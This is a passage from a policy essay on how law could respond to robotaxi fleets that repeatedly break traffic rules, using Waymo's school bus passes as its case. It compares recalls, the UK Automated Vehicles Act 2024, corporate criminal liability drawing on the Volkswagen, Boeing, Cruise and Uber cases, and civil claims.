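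A fleet also isn't always one driver in the strict sense. While Waymo was installing its school bus update in stages, its cars were running different versions of the software. The pass on 12 January followed a remote agent's mistake. It makes more sense to keep the record against the operator, which is responsible for both the software and the remote staff. The operator could then try to show that particular violations are no longer good evidence of how its cars will behave. California's procedure for lifting restrictions already works somewhat like this.

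A more practical objection is that a suspension takes away good driving along with bad. By September 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California. If the DMV suspended the company, many of those passengers would presumably travel with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. If those drivers were more dangerous overall, the suspension would cause more injuries than it prevented. This problem seldom arises when a court suspends one bad taxi driver, because the replacement will probably be better.

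This objection is strong against a total suspension but much weaker against a narrow restriction. Austin ISD's demand would have left Waymo free to operate for almost 16 hours a day. A regulator could have asked for even less, such as keeping the cars off streets with school bus stops while the buses were running. Passengers would have lost some trips at inconvenient times, but the children would have been safe from the cars whatever was wrong with the software.

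However, a school bus flaw is unusually easy to contain with limits on hours and streets, because buses run on fixed routes at fixed times. If a policy sometimes misjudges pedestrians at ordinary junctions, no such limit will remove the danger without removing most of the service. A regulator also has to know when a policy fails before it can write a narrow restriction, and it may not be able to work that out from a list of violations. Even Waymo's engineers had to investigate before they understood why their cars were passing stopped school buses.

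## Third view: treat the repeated violation as a defect to repair

Supporters of the third view want the law to start with that kind of investigation and punish the operator only afterward, if at all. The operator would have to find out why its cars broke a rule, correct the policy in every car and show that the correction worked.

This approach is more attractive for software than for ordinary machinery. A carmaker that recalls a faulty airbag has to persuade owners to visit a garage, and American owners leave roughly a quarter of recalled cars unrepaired. Waymo had updated the software in every affected car before it filed its school bus recall.

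An operator also knows more about a violation than the police do, because it holds the code and the car's recordings. If every report can become evidence against the company, its managers have a reason to look less closely for violations. Aviation regulators address this problem by treating those who report more leniently. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Airlines can usually avoid a fine too if they promptly disclose a violation and fix its cause. Pilots and other aviation staff have sent NASA well over a million reports, although nobody can say how many would have reported without the scheme.

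*Automated Vehicles* (2022) makes the fullest case for repair. It is a joint report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law in Great Britain. The commissions wanted a "no-blame safety culture that learns from mistakes". On this view, once a regulator knows that a car broke a speed limit because its map was out of date, convicting the company adds little to correcting the map. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, a British trade body, also asked for a cooperative regulator, with criminal liability only for extreme behaviour. Its members have an obvious interest in that outcome, but the argument about reporting does not depend on who makes it.

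### How a US recall works

American recall law dates from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. It applies when a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The statute barely defines a defect, so the courts have supplied most of the detail.

In a 1975 case about truck wheels that broke, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use. The number had to be more than trivial, and what counted as significant depended partly on how important the part was to safe driving. Two years later, in a case about Cadillac steering parts, the same court found an unreasonable risk even though General Motors argued that few people had been hurt. NHTSA therefore does not have to wait for a car to hit a child before it acts. In 2016 the agency issued guidance confirming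 that software can be defective.

A manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of deciding that one exists. It cannot postpone this duty by avoiding a decision, because courts also consider when it should have decided. The report describes the defect, the vehicles, the events that led to the decision and the planned remedy. The manufacturer must then notify owners, normally within 60 days, and repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its price, as the manufacturer chooses.

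Waymo's school bus recall shows that the date a company "decides" on a recall can matter a great deal. Its senior board chose a recall more than a month after a committee had approved an early fix, and an investigator could reasonably ask whether the company should have decided sooner. There appears to be no public finding that Waymo reported late.

NHTSA can take a reluctant manufacturer through several stages:

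1. Staff screen complaints, crash reports and manufacturers' data for signs of a defect.
2. In a preliminary evaluation, they ask the manufacturer for records and judge how serious the problem may be. The inquiry into the Atlanta video began here.
3. In an engineering analysis, they examine the suspected defect in more depth, sometimes with their own tests.
4. If the evidence is strong enough, the agency asks the manufacturer to recall the vehicles.
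5. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency can hold a public meeting and order a recall, which the manufacturer can fight in court.

Few cases reach the last stage because most manufacturers file a "voluntary" recall first, as Waymo did. They must then make the same repairs and file the same reports as if NHTSA had ordered the recall. If NHTSA later finds through a recall query, such as RQ26006, that the remedy was inadequate, it can order the manufacturer to do more.

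A software update counts as a repair, but a company must still file a recall notice if the update corrects a safety defect. NHTSA told Tesla this in October 2021, when it asked why the company had changed how its driver-assistance software detected emergency vehicles without filing a recall. This explains why Waymo filed a notice when no car still needed the fix. Outsiders could learn the cause and the dates from the filing, and NHTSA could check later incidents against it.

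Recalls matter more here because no federal safety standard covers how driving software should treat a school bus, and NHTSA is unlikely to write one quickly. *Regulating Robotaxis*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, notes that the agency finds it easier to investigate and recall vehicles than to make rules.

### When breaking a traffic law is a defect

A recall depends on whether a car's behaviour creates an unreasonable risk to safety, not on whether the car has broken a state traffic law, which NHTSA does not enforce. Driving past a school bus's stop arm while children are crossing easily meets that test. The Tesla feature that let cars roll through stop signs also met it, and the company recalled the feature in 2022.

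A driver decides how fast an ordinary car goes, so the car is not defective merely because it can reach 120 miles an hour. When a software policy controls the speed, speeding becomes part of how the vehicle performs. Repeated dangerous speeding could then be a defect, though going two miles an hour over the limit to keep up with traffic probably would not be.

Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco mostly fall outside recall law, because stopping in a tow-away zone is illegal but seldom creates much risk of a crash, however often the fleet does it. Blocking a fire engine is harder to classify. The delay could kill someone in a burning building, but the statute defines vehicle safety in terms of accidents caused by a vehicle's design or performance, and a house fire doesn't fit that wording well.

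A car can also be defective while doing something that is normally lawful. In the crash that led to Cruise losing its California permits, one of its cars hit a pedestrian and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. Drivers are usually supposed to pull over after a collision, but the software did so without detecting where she was. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 because of the crash.

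### The British alternative

Britain has tried to extend the idea of repair to every traffic violation, including fairly harmless ones. British authorities could already order recalls of dangerous products, but only when lesser measures would not be enough. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission concluded that recalls alone were too inflexible for the problems self-driving cars would bring. The bus company FirstGroup gave them the example of a car that strays into a bus lane, which may endanger no one but can hold up as many as 100 people on a bus.

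The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* puts much of the Commissions' scheme into law. Before a car may drive itself, the government has to authorise it, and a company has to take responsibility for how it drives. This company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is the "authorised self-driving entity". While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding. The user still has to insure the car, make sure that children wear seat belts, and take over when the system gives a proper warning. A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator oversees it, and the same company can be both the operator and the authorised self-driving entity.

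The Act requires the government to publish safety principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's consultation on the draft principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), treats this as a higher standard than the average driver meets, because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. The Department wants to judge cars by their behaviour, and suggests that the principles could also guide decisions about sanctions. The law firm DAC Beachcroft lists ten draft principles, the first of which is to follow traffic law and the Highway Code. A fleet that kept breaking those rules could therefore fail to meet the principles even if it had never crashed.

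When a car does commit a traffic infraction, the government can choose from several sanctions.

| Sanction | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance notice | After an infraction or a breach of the regulations | Requires steps to make similar infractions less likely |
| Redress notice | After either, if road users suffered loss, inconvenience or annoyance | Requires the company to put the harm right or compensate for it |
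| Monetary penalty | After either, or if the company ignores a notice | Imposes a fine, up to a maximum that may depend on turnover |
| Suspension or withdrawal | Mainly for serious breaches or ignored notices, as the Commissions intended | Removes the permission for the cars to drive themselves |

A compliance notice suits a fleet well because one notice can cover every car the company is responsible for and deal with many infractions. Britain has no law against passing a stopped school bus, but if it did, a regulator could have responded to Austin's 19 passes with a single notice setting a deadline for ending them. A notice can also require a company to refrain from doing something, so this one might have kept the cars off the road during school hours until the deadline.

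The regulator has to warn the company before issuing any of these notices and consider its response, although an urgent suspension can take effect without the usual procedure. The Commissions expected regulators to start with advice and warnings and to save the heaviest penalties for companies that ignored a compliance order. The Department for Transport's *Research on automated vehicles and sanctions systems* describes a similar sequence as common elsewhere, with regulators moving from routine monitoring to early resolution and then enforcement. However, the Act does not require the regulator to take these steps in order, so it can fine a company for a first infraction.

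### Why the Commissions rejected automatic fines

A human driver who stops in a box junction can expect a £130 fine. The Commissions did not want the company behind a self-driving car to be fined automatically for the same infraction. Once the regulator had established that the system was driving, it would ask the company how and why the infraction happened before choosing a sanction. In the first consultation, 84 of the 101 respondents to a question on this agreed.

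The Commissions valued infractions partly as early warnings, because a car that misreads a harmless sign may later misread a more important one. They also thought that criminal cases took too long, cost too much and had uncertain results. They feared that overly harsh penalties might lead senior managers to cover up wrongdoing instead of exposing it.

The Commissions said that for technical problems the regulator should specify the result and leave the method to the company, which would understand its own system much better. They agreed with Five AI, a British developer, which had warned that a change ordered by a regulator could make a car worse at something else. If a car hesitated to merge, for instance, its maker might prefer to improve the sensors rather than the software.

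They did not expect companies to report many infractions themselves, because software may not be able to detect its own mistakes. That may be too pessimistic for a closely monitored fleet. Waymo's own monitoring detected its first school bus event weeks before NHTSA opened its inquiry.

### The Act in late 2026

Nobody has yet tested these sanctions on a working fleet. Almost all of the Act's provisions depend on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make later, as Wright, Argo and Machin (2026) explain in *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation*. The government's call for evidence closed in March 2026 and included questions about monetary penalties. In June the Department for Transport still had to consult on the details of authorisation. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the Future of Automated Vehicles* gives 2027 as the target for implementing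 the whole Act.

Some driverless services may start sooner. The government launched a pilot programme in May 2026, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles* (2026). The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that companies were testing cars in the city and hoped to carry passengers before the end of the year. No fully driverless passenger service had yet launched in Europe. The national government issues permits for these services, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority.

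### Limits of repair

A recall corrects a product without punishing anyone for what the product has already done. Waymo's recall imposed no fine for the passes and gave nothing to the families whose children were in the road. The British Act goes further and lets a regulator fine a company for an infraction and order it to make amends. The Commissions suggested that a company whose cars repeatedly misused bus lanes could have to compensate delayed bus passengers. Under an earlier law, people injured by a self-driving car can already claim from its insurer without proving that anyone was at fault.

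A more serious weakness is that the company usually writes both the description of the defect and the remedy. It can repair the defect it described while its cars still break the same law for other reasons, as Waymo's pass on 12 January showed. A British compliance notice would handle this better because it could require the company to prevent similar infractions whatever their cause. The regulator would still need enough expertise to tell whether the company's solution was likely to work. Oxbotica, another British developer, doubted that a regulator would know enough to decide what steps a company should take.

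A repair can also fail or introduce a new fault. A software update introduced the school bus defect. NHTSA opened its recall query almost 11 months after Waymo filed the recall and nearly a year after the corrective update had reached the whole fleet, which is a long time for a policy that drives millions of miles a week.

Defenders of this approach reply that it does punish companies for reporting late or dishonestly. General Motors paid NHTSA $35 million in 2014 after taking about a decade to recall cars whose ignition switches could cut the engine and disable the airbags. Cruise paid the agency $1.5 million in 2024 because its early crash reports had left out that the car dragged the pedestrian. These penalties only partly support the reply. General Motors' victim fund accepted claims for 124 deaths, and $35 million was tiny for a company with annual revenue of about $155 billion.

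The British penalties for dishonesty can be harsher. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it a crime to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information, and a more serious offence applies if someone dies or is seriously injured. Senior managers can be liable too. The Commissions considered these offences essential because the regulator would rely heavily on what companies told it. They also worried about a "radical asymmetry" if human drivers went to prison for causing deaths while companies faced nothing comparable.

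However, the Commissions rejected a general duty to volunteer safety-critical information as it came to light, partly because a company might struggle to say when a suspicion had become knowledge. They preferred regular requests from the regulator. The American duty to report a defect within five working days is stricter about disclosure. But recall law does not stop an operator that reports promptly and truthfully from running its own cars while it works on the repair, or penalise it for the violations they commit in the meantime.

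## Fourth view: hold the company criminally responsible

Supporters of the fourth view think a company may be committing a crime if its managers know that its cars keep breaking a law that protects people and leave them on the road. They argue that each further day of driving is a choice, and that the company is answerable for it even though nobody was behind the wheel. Unlike a recall, a criminal conviction is a public judgment that the company did wrong, and a court can add a fine, probation or an outside monitor.

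The argument is strongest when a company writes the violation into the software on purpose. Tesla's rolling-stop feature took cars through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour if the cars detected nobody nearby. People at Tesla decided in advance that thousands of cars would break the law, whereas a human driver who rolls through a stop makes that decision for one junction. Waymo's school bus flaw was a side effect of a software release, so the case for condemning the company depends mainly on what it did after it found out.

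Criminal law has trouble with both situations because it usually finds a company guilty by first finding a guilty person inside it.

### How a company becomes guilty

Federal courts in the United States apply a very broad form of vicarious liability. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the New York Central railroad, whose assistant traffic manager had arranged illegal rebates for a sugar company. The railroad objected that a fine would punish its innocent shareholders. The Court saw "every reason in public policy" to hold a company responsible for what its agents knew and intended. A company can now be guilty of almost any federal crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the employee was disobeying orders.

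Thomas (2021), in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad—Worse, It's Too Narrow*, observes that critics have attacked this rule's breadth for more than a century while almost ignoring the misconduct it misses. For example, it can miss a crime whose elements are spread across several employees.

The "collective knowledge" theory is meant to address that. In the 1980s a customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the reports required by law. The trial judge let the jury add together what different employees knew, and in 1987 a federal appeals court approved. Few courts elsewhere have adopted the theory. It also pools only knowledge, so a prosecutor still has to show that the company did something, or failed to do something it was required to do.

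The Model Penal Code, a template published by the American Law Institute in 1962 and partly copied by many states, is narrower for most serious crimes. The company is guilty only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the offence. A high managerial agent is someone senior enough for their conduct to represent the company's practice. Texas has a similar rule for felonies. "Recklessly tolerated" is the most useful part in a fleet case because it doesn't require that a manager wanted the cars to pass school buses, although there must still be an underlying offence.

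English law traditionally gave companies more protection. A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a discount and then sold it at full price. In the resulting case, the House of Lords held in 1971 that the shop's manager was too junior to count as the company, because only people who formed its "directing mind and will" did. This identification rule favoured large companies, whose directors are rarely involved in daily operations.

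Parliament widened the rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A company now commits fraud, bribery or another listed economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, which would probably include the head of safety at a robotaxi company. In 2025 the government proposed, in the Crime and Policing Bill, to extend the rule to all offences. The rule would then cover dangerous driving, but only if a senior manager had committed the offence.

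### When no employee committed the offence

These rules work well enough when employees design software to break the law. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis gives the example of competing poster sellers on Amazon who agreed to match each other's prices and programmed their algorithms to do it. Although the algorithms then ran largely by themselves, the crime was the sellers' agreement, and prosecutors had no trouble charging it.

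Waymo's August release is closer to the cases that worry Diamantis. Large teams write the software, and a violation may depend on every engineer's contribution without any single one being enough to cause it. Much of the behaviour comes from machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples, so the software can do things that nobody on the team foresaw. Parts may also come from other companies. If everyone involved took reasonable care, a prosecutor has no employee's crime to attribute to the company, and combining what those people knew doesn't create one.

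Diamantis argues that this rewards companies for automating. An employer that replaces a reckless driver with software that drives just as dangerously no longer has a driver whose guilt could be attributed to it. His earlier article, *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), warns that companies will therefore become increasingly immune to civil and criminal liability. The warning is now somewhat out of date for ordinary traffic offences, because states such as Texas send the operator a citation regardless of who was at fault. It still applies to crimes that require a mental state, including manslaughter and reckless endangerment.

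Under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way it organises its activities causes a death and falls far below what could reasonably be expected, provided that senior management played a substantial part in the failure. Prosecutors do not have to identify one manager who was guilty of manslaughter. But the Act applies only to deaths, so a company whose cars narrowly missed dozens of children would not have committed this offence.

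A prosecutor could also charge the company for keeping the software running rather than for what the software did. The prosecutor could argue that when Waymo refused Austin ISD's demand to stop service at school hours, someone senior consciously accepted a serious risk to children. Waymo could answer that its update had reached every car three days before the demand and that it had reason to believe the update worked. That defence is reasonable for late November but would be harder to repeat after each further pass, though a pass caused by a remote agent's mistake would be little evidence of whether managers knew the software was still faulty. No prosecutor appears to have brought such a charge.

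### Diamantis's proposals

Diamantis proposes that harm caused by an algorithm should count as the company's own conduct when the company both controls the algorithm and benefits from it. A company has control if, for example, it designed the algorithm, monitors it, and can modify it, override it or shut it down. It benefits if it claims a substantial share of the value the algorithm produces.

A test based on benefit or control alone would hold the wrong companies responsible. If the test considered only benefit, a business that uses Google could be responsible for harm that Google's algorithm causes, because users may benefit from search more than Google does. Diamantis cites an estimate that people value internet search at about $17,500 a user, far more than Google earns from each of them. If the test considered only control, a social media company could be responsible for a user's crime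 even though the company made no money from it.

Robotaxi operators clearly meet both parts of the test. Waymo develops the policy, monitors the fleet, can update or ground every car, and collects the fares. The test is harder to apply when one company buys a machine from another. In 2015, a robot at a Michigan car parts plant entered an area it should not have and killed a worker, Wanda Holbrook. The plant's owner benefited from the robot but may not have been able to modify or stop it. If so, Diamantis would hold responsible whoever designed it or had that power.

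*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) puts the idea in a form that lawyers may find more familiar. It proposes that the law treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. Prosecutors could then use the existing rules on employees' crimes.

Diamantis addresses the proposal mainly to judges, who created federal vicarious liability and could extend it without Congress. This is realistic in federal courts but less so in many states, where criminal codes define a company's agents as people. Judges are also reluctant to expand a crime retroactively, because defendants are entitled to know in advance what is criminal. A legislature could make the same change and give fair warning.

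The control and benefit test establishes only that the company acted. That may be enough for speeding, but manslaughter also requires a mental state, and an algorithm has no guilty mind to attribute to the company. Diamantis would infer the company's mental state from patterns of harmful conduct, whether by people or software. For negligence, *Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes comparing how often an algorithm causes injury with the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. If "the same thing" means driving in general, a fleet could repeatedly pass school buses illegally without being negligent, as long as it injured fewer people per mile overall. To find the school bus violations negligent, a court would have to define the activity more narrowly.

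*The Google Made Me Do It* (Westbrook, 2017) instead proposed leaving tickets and strict-liability crimes with the human who operates the car, who could recover the cost of the crimes from the manufacturer. The manufacturer might face charges if the car negligently killed someone. This arrangement is plausible for a privately owned self-driving car but makes little sense for a robotaxi, which may carry only a passenger who chose nothing but the destination, or no one at all, like Waymo's car on East Oltorf Street.

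### Four companies and their software

Four well-known cases show what prosecutors have done in practice.

| Company | Charge against the company | The alleged crime | Outcome for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by false statements | Cheating on emissions tests and destroying evidence | Guilty plea in 2017, $2.8 billion criminal fine, three years' probation and an independent monitor |
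| Boeing | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Misleading the aviation regulator about flight software | Settlement in 2021, then dismissal in 2025 under a second deal worth $1.1 billion |
| Cruise | Providing a false record to influence a federal investigation | Leaving the dragging of a pedestrian out of a crash report | Deferred prosecution in 2024 and a $500,000 fine |
| Uber | None | None | No prosecution of the company |

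The Volkswagen emissions case is the closest example of a crime carried out by software. Software in the company's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. The law allowed civil penalties for each car, but three criminal counts covered the whole scheme. The counts were based on the conduct of employees, who had designed the software to deceive regulators, lied about it to regulators and customers, and deleted files when the investigation began. American judges sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. In 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers.

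Boeing's case is the best match for a fleet whose instances share a flaw. MCAS, software that could automatically push an aircraft's nose down, contributed to two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia less than five months later. Prosecutors alleged that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about changes to MCAS, according to *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on the victims' families' challenge. Prosecutors did not charge Boeing with causing the deaths.

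In January 2021 Boeing admitted responsibility for the deception under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but promise to drop it if the company meets the agreement's terms. The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records what followed. In May 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms of the plea that December. In May 2025 Boeing and the department signed a non-prosecution agreement instead, and O'Connor dismissed the charge in November.

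The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026. In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). A jury had already acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, the only individual prosecutors charged. Boeing has conceded more in civil court, where it admitted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*).

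The Cruise case arose from a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her 20 feet. The California State Assembly background paper says the DMV acted against Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run cars in California without a human driver. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and it accepted a $500,000 fine and three years of supervision under a deferred prosecution agreement. The fine was minor compared with the loss of its permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

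The Uber case did not centre on a comparable lie. In March 2018 one of the company's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept reclassifying her and was not designed to account for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone.

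A county prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its safety drivers and inadequate safety culture. Diamantis thinks the driving should have counted as Uber's own act because Uber controlled the car and benefited from it. Prosecutors would still have had to prove a mental state, such as the reckless disregard for safety that Arizona's reckless driving law requires.

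### Why the charges were about deception

In all three corporate prosecutions, the crime involved deceiving a regulator, and in Volkswagen's case customers too. Existing doctrines handle lies well because a particular employee usually tells them, on a particular date and often in writing. A prosecutor with that written evidence does not need to attribute intent to the software.

The pattern also reflects who brought the cases. Federal prosecutors are responsible for protecting federal agencies from fraud, but they had no general federal manslaughter law to use for the crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia. State and county prosecutors normally handle deaths on American roads, but they have fewer resources and seldom take on a large manufacturer, and it was a county prosecutor who decided not to charge Uber.

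Prosecutors can charge companies for causing harm, though. In 1980 an Indiana jury tried Ford for reckless homicide after three young women burned to death in a Pinto, a car whose fuel tank was vulnerable in rear collisions. The jury acquitted Ford, but the judge had allowed a trial over one design repeated across many cars. Forty years later the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained power line started a wildfire. That prosecution was based on neglect and did not depend on a lie. Four software cases are therefore too few to show that a company must deceive someone before it can be guilty.

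In some cases, the deception also contributed to the physical harm. In October 2022, Judge O'Connor found that Boeing's conspiracy had directly harmed the people who died, which made them crime victims with legal rights in the case. He reasoned that the FAA would have required more pilot training if it had known the truth about MCAS. Volkswagen's software cheated the emissions tests and also let the cars pollute more on the road. Cruise's deception was separate from the physical harm, because the company filed its false report after the pedestrian was injured.

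In practice, robotaxi operators currently face a much clearer criminal risk for misleading a regulator about a violation than for the violation itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act has a similar emphasis, with offences for giving false safety information or withholding it. Criminal law therefore helps support recalls, which depend on honest reports, but it does much less for parents in Austin if an operator reports every pass truthfully and keeps driving.

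### Objections and replies

The standard objection to corporate fines is still the one New York Central raised, that they punish innocent shareholders. Diamantis replies that shareholders take the profits when a company does well and can fairly bear the losses when it harms someone. He concedes that this argument is weaker for employees and creditors, since the people who get the largest bonuses in good years may also have the safest jobs in bad ones. A fine may also be too small to change a company's behaviour. Boeing's $1.1 billion settlement, part of which went to victims' families and compliance work, came to less than 2 per cent of its 2024 revenue.

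Prosecutors can also charge individuals. A prison sentence can't be passed on to shareholders, and Volkswagen's managers had reason to take Schmidt's seven-year sentence seriously. But prosecutors tend to charge the people closest to the event, who are often junior. In the Uber case, only the safety driver was convicted, who had no say in how the software classified pedestrians. Senior managers are harder to convict because prosecutors must prove what they personally knew.

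Boeing's critics object instead that prosecutors settle with large companies and courts can do little about it. O'Connor said the final deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the safety of passengers (Insurance Journal, 2026), but he concluded that he had no authority to reject it. The families had also challenged the original 2021 agreement. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit held that their challenge came too early, and in 2026 it held that the issue was moot because Boeing's breach had already ended the agreement. Their lawyer criticized these rulings in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Each step of the court's reasoning is defensible, but the families never got a ruling on whether the punishment was adequate.

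Prosecutors have reasons to settle. The Justice Department said that a trial might spare Boeing any further punishment, according to Fortune (2025). Prosecutors also worry about destroying a company. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a 2002 conviction that the Supreme Court overturned three years later. A conviction might also have endangered Boeing's government contracts.

Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. In England, a deferred prosecution agreement takes effect only if a judge finds that it is in the interests of justice and its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. A settlement can also require an independent monitor who has access to the company and reports to prosecutors. Volkswagen had one for three years, but Boeing's final agreement let it choose its own compliance consultant. For a fleet operator, a monitor with engineering expertise could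 be more useful than the fine, because someone outside the company would see the incident data and check whether a repair had worked.

The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission raised the most serious objection, warning that harsh penalties might lead managers to hide problems. This objection is weak against prosecutions for deception, which punish only companies that mislead. It is stronger against proposals to make the software's conduct itself a serious crime, because an honest incident report could then become the main evidence against the company that filed it.

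Prosecutors can reduce this risk by giving credit for self-reporting. Since May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division has promised not to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports its misconduct, cooperates fully and corrects the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The promise does not bind the state and county prosecutors who would handle most driving offences. It also doesn't help much when a school bus camera has already recorded the violation, because a company generally has to come forward before the authorities know.

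## Fifth view: let civil claims set the price

Supporters of the fifth view would rely mostly on civil claims, because a criminal case needs a prosecutor willing to take on a large company, while an injured person needs only a lawyer who expects to win. People injured by a fleet would sue the operator, and its total bill would grow with the harm its cars did. No official would have to decide in advance how much a company should pay for passing a school bus.

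In *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith explains how the cost of civil claims could influence a company. If a company can predict its liability costs, it builds them into its prices, so the safer of two otherwise identical products should be cheaper. Smith expected the makers of automated cars to bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie", because software would cause a larger share of fewer crashes. Robotaxi services might be better than carmakers at pricing in these costs, since they can adjust their fares as claims come in.

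### One crash, three claims

Suppose a robotaxi in Austin stops for a school bus, then drives past the stop arm because of a flaw like the one Waymo recalled. It hits an eight-year-old crossing to the bus and breaks her leg. Her family could claim that the car drove carelessly or that its software was defective. Under a proposed third system, they would only have to show that the car injured her.

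In an ordinary negligence claim, the family has to show that the driver was careless and that this caused the injury. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a driver who breaks a safety law without a good excuse automatically counts as careless, as long as the law is meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of accident. A law about stopping for school buses is meant to protect a child crossing to one. Not every state goes this far. California presumes that the driver was careless but lets the driver rebut this.

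Suing is difficult because the driver was software, which owes nobody a duty of care. Texas law specifies who is responsible for a driverless car's traffic violations, but not whether a family can sue over the software's negligent driving. The law professor William Widen and Philip Koopman would solve this with a legal fiction, the "computer driver". In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they ask legislatures to let injured people sue the manufacturer for any negligent driving by its automated system. Their draft statute, in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (2024), compares the system with an attentive, unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. If the human would have taken more care, the manufacturer is liable, and nobody has to find the faulty code. The manufacturer keeps a human driver's defences, including the argument that the victim was partly at fault.

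The benchmark is a "reasonable driver", not an average one, as Koopman stresses in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023). Human drivers in Austin often pass stopped school buses, but that wouldn't excuse the company. A good overall safety record wouldn't excuse it either. A person who saves 1,000 lives does not earn "a coupon for one free homicide", as Koopman and Widen point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024).

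Some courts might accept such a claim without a new statute. In 2018 a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, sued General Motors on the theory that one of Cruise's test cars had itself driven negligently, but the case settled before a court ruled on that theory. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2020) argues that judges can often infer fault from the detailed records these cars keep, as they have long inferred it from accidents that "speak for themselves".

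The second claim, design defect, concerns the product rather than the driving. American courts use two tests. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Many courts refuse to use this test for complicated technology, although jurors hardly need an engineer's help to decide what they expect of a robotaxi at a stop arm. Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. In Texas, the girl's lawyers would have to prove that a safer alternative existed.

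Waymo's earlier software would help plaintiffs, because the versions before the August 2025 release apparently did not have this flaw. Plaintiffs would have more trouble using the November update, since courts generally exclude later repairs as proof of a defect to avoid discouraging companies from making repairs. Waymo could reply that the older software was worse at something else. Both sides would then need experts to compare two versions of software that Waymo regards as a trade secret.

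The damages for a broken leg may not cover the cost of making that argument, which is the main reason Widen and Koopman prefer negligence for everyday crashes. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), Koopman told a House subcommittee that product liability should be "a last resort" rather than the only option after a car runs a red light.

Abraham and Rabin (2018), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, would eventually abandon both claims. They doubt that courts can decide what a reasonable alternative design is when machine learning keeps revising the software. They also cite research from the 1980s in which legal fees consumed 45 cents of every dollar spent on car accident claims. Most such claims are for negligence, so Widen and Koopman's proposal would still be expensive, though less so than litigation over software.

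Their alternative, "Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility", resembles workers' compensation. Manufacturers would pay into a fund that covers nearly all bodily injuries arising from the operation of highly automated cars, whether or not anyone was at fault. The fund would pay:

- all medical expenses
- up to $1 million for lost wages
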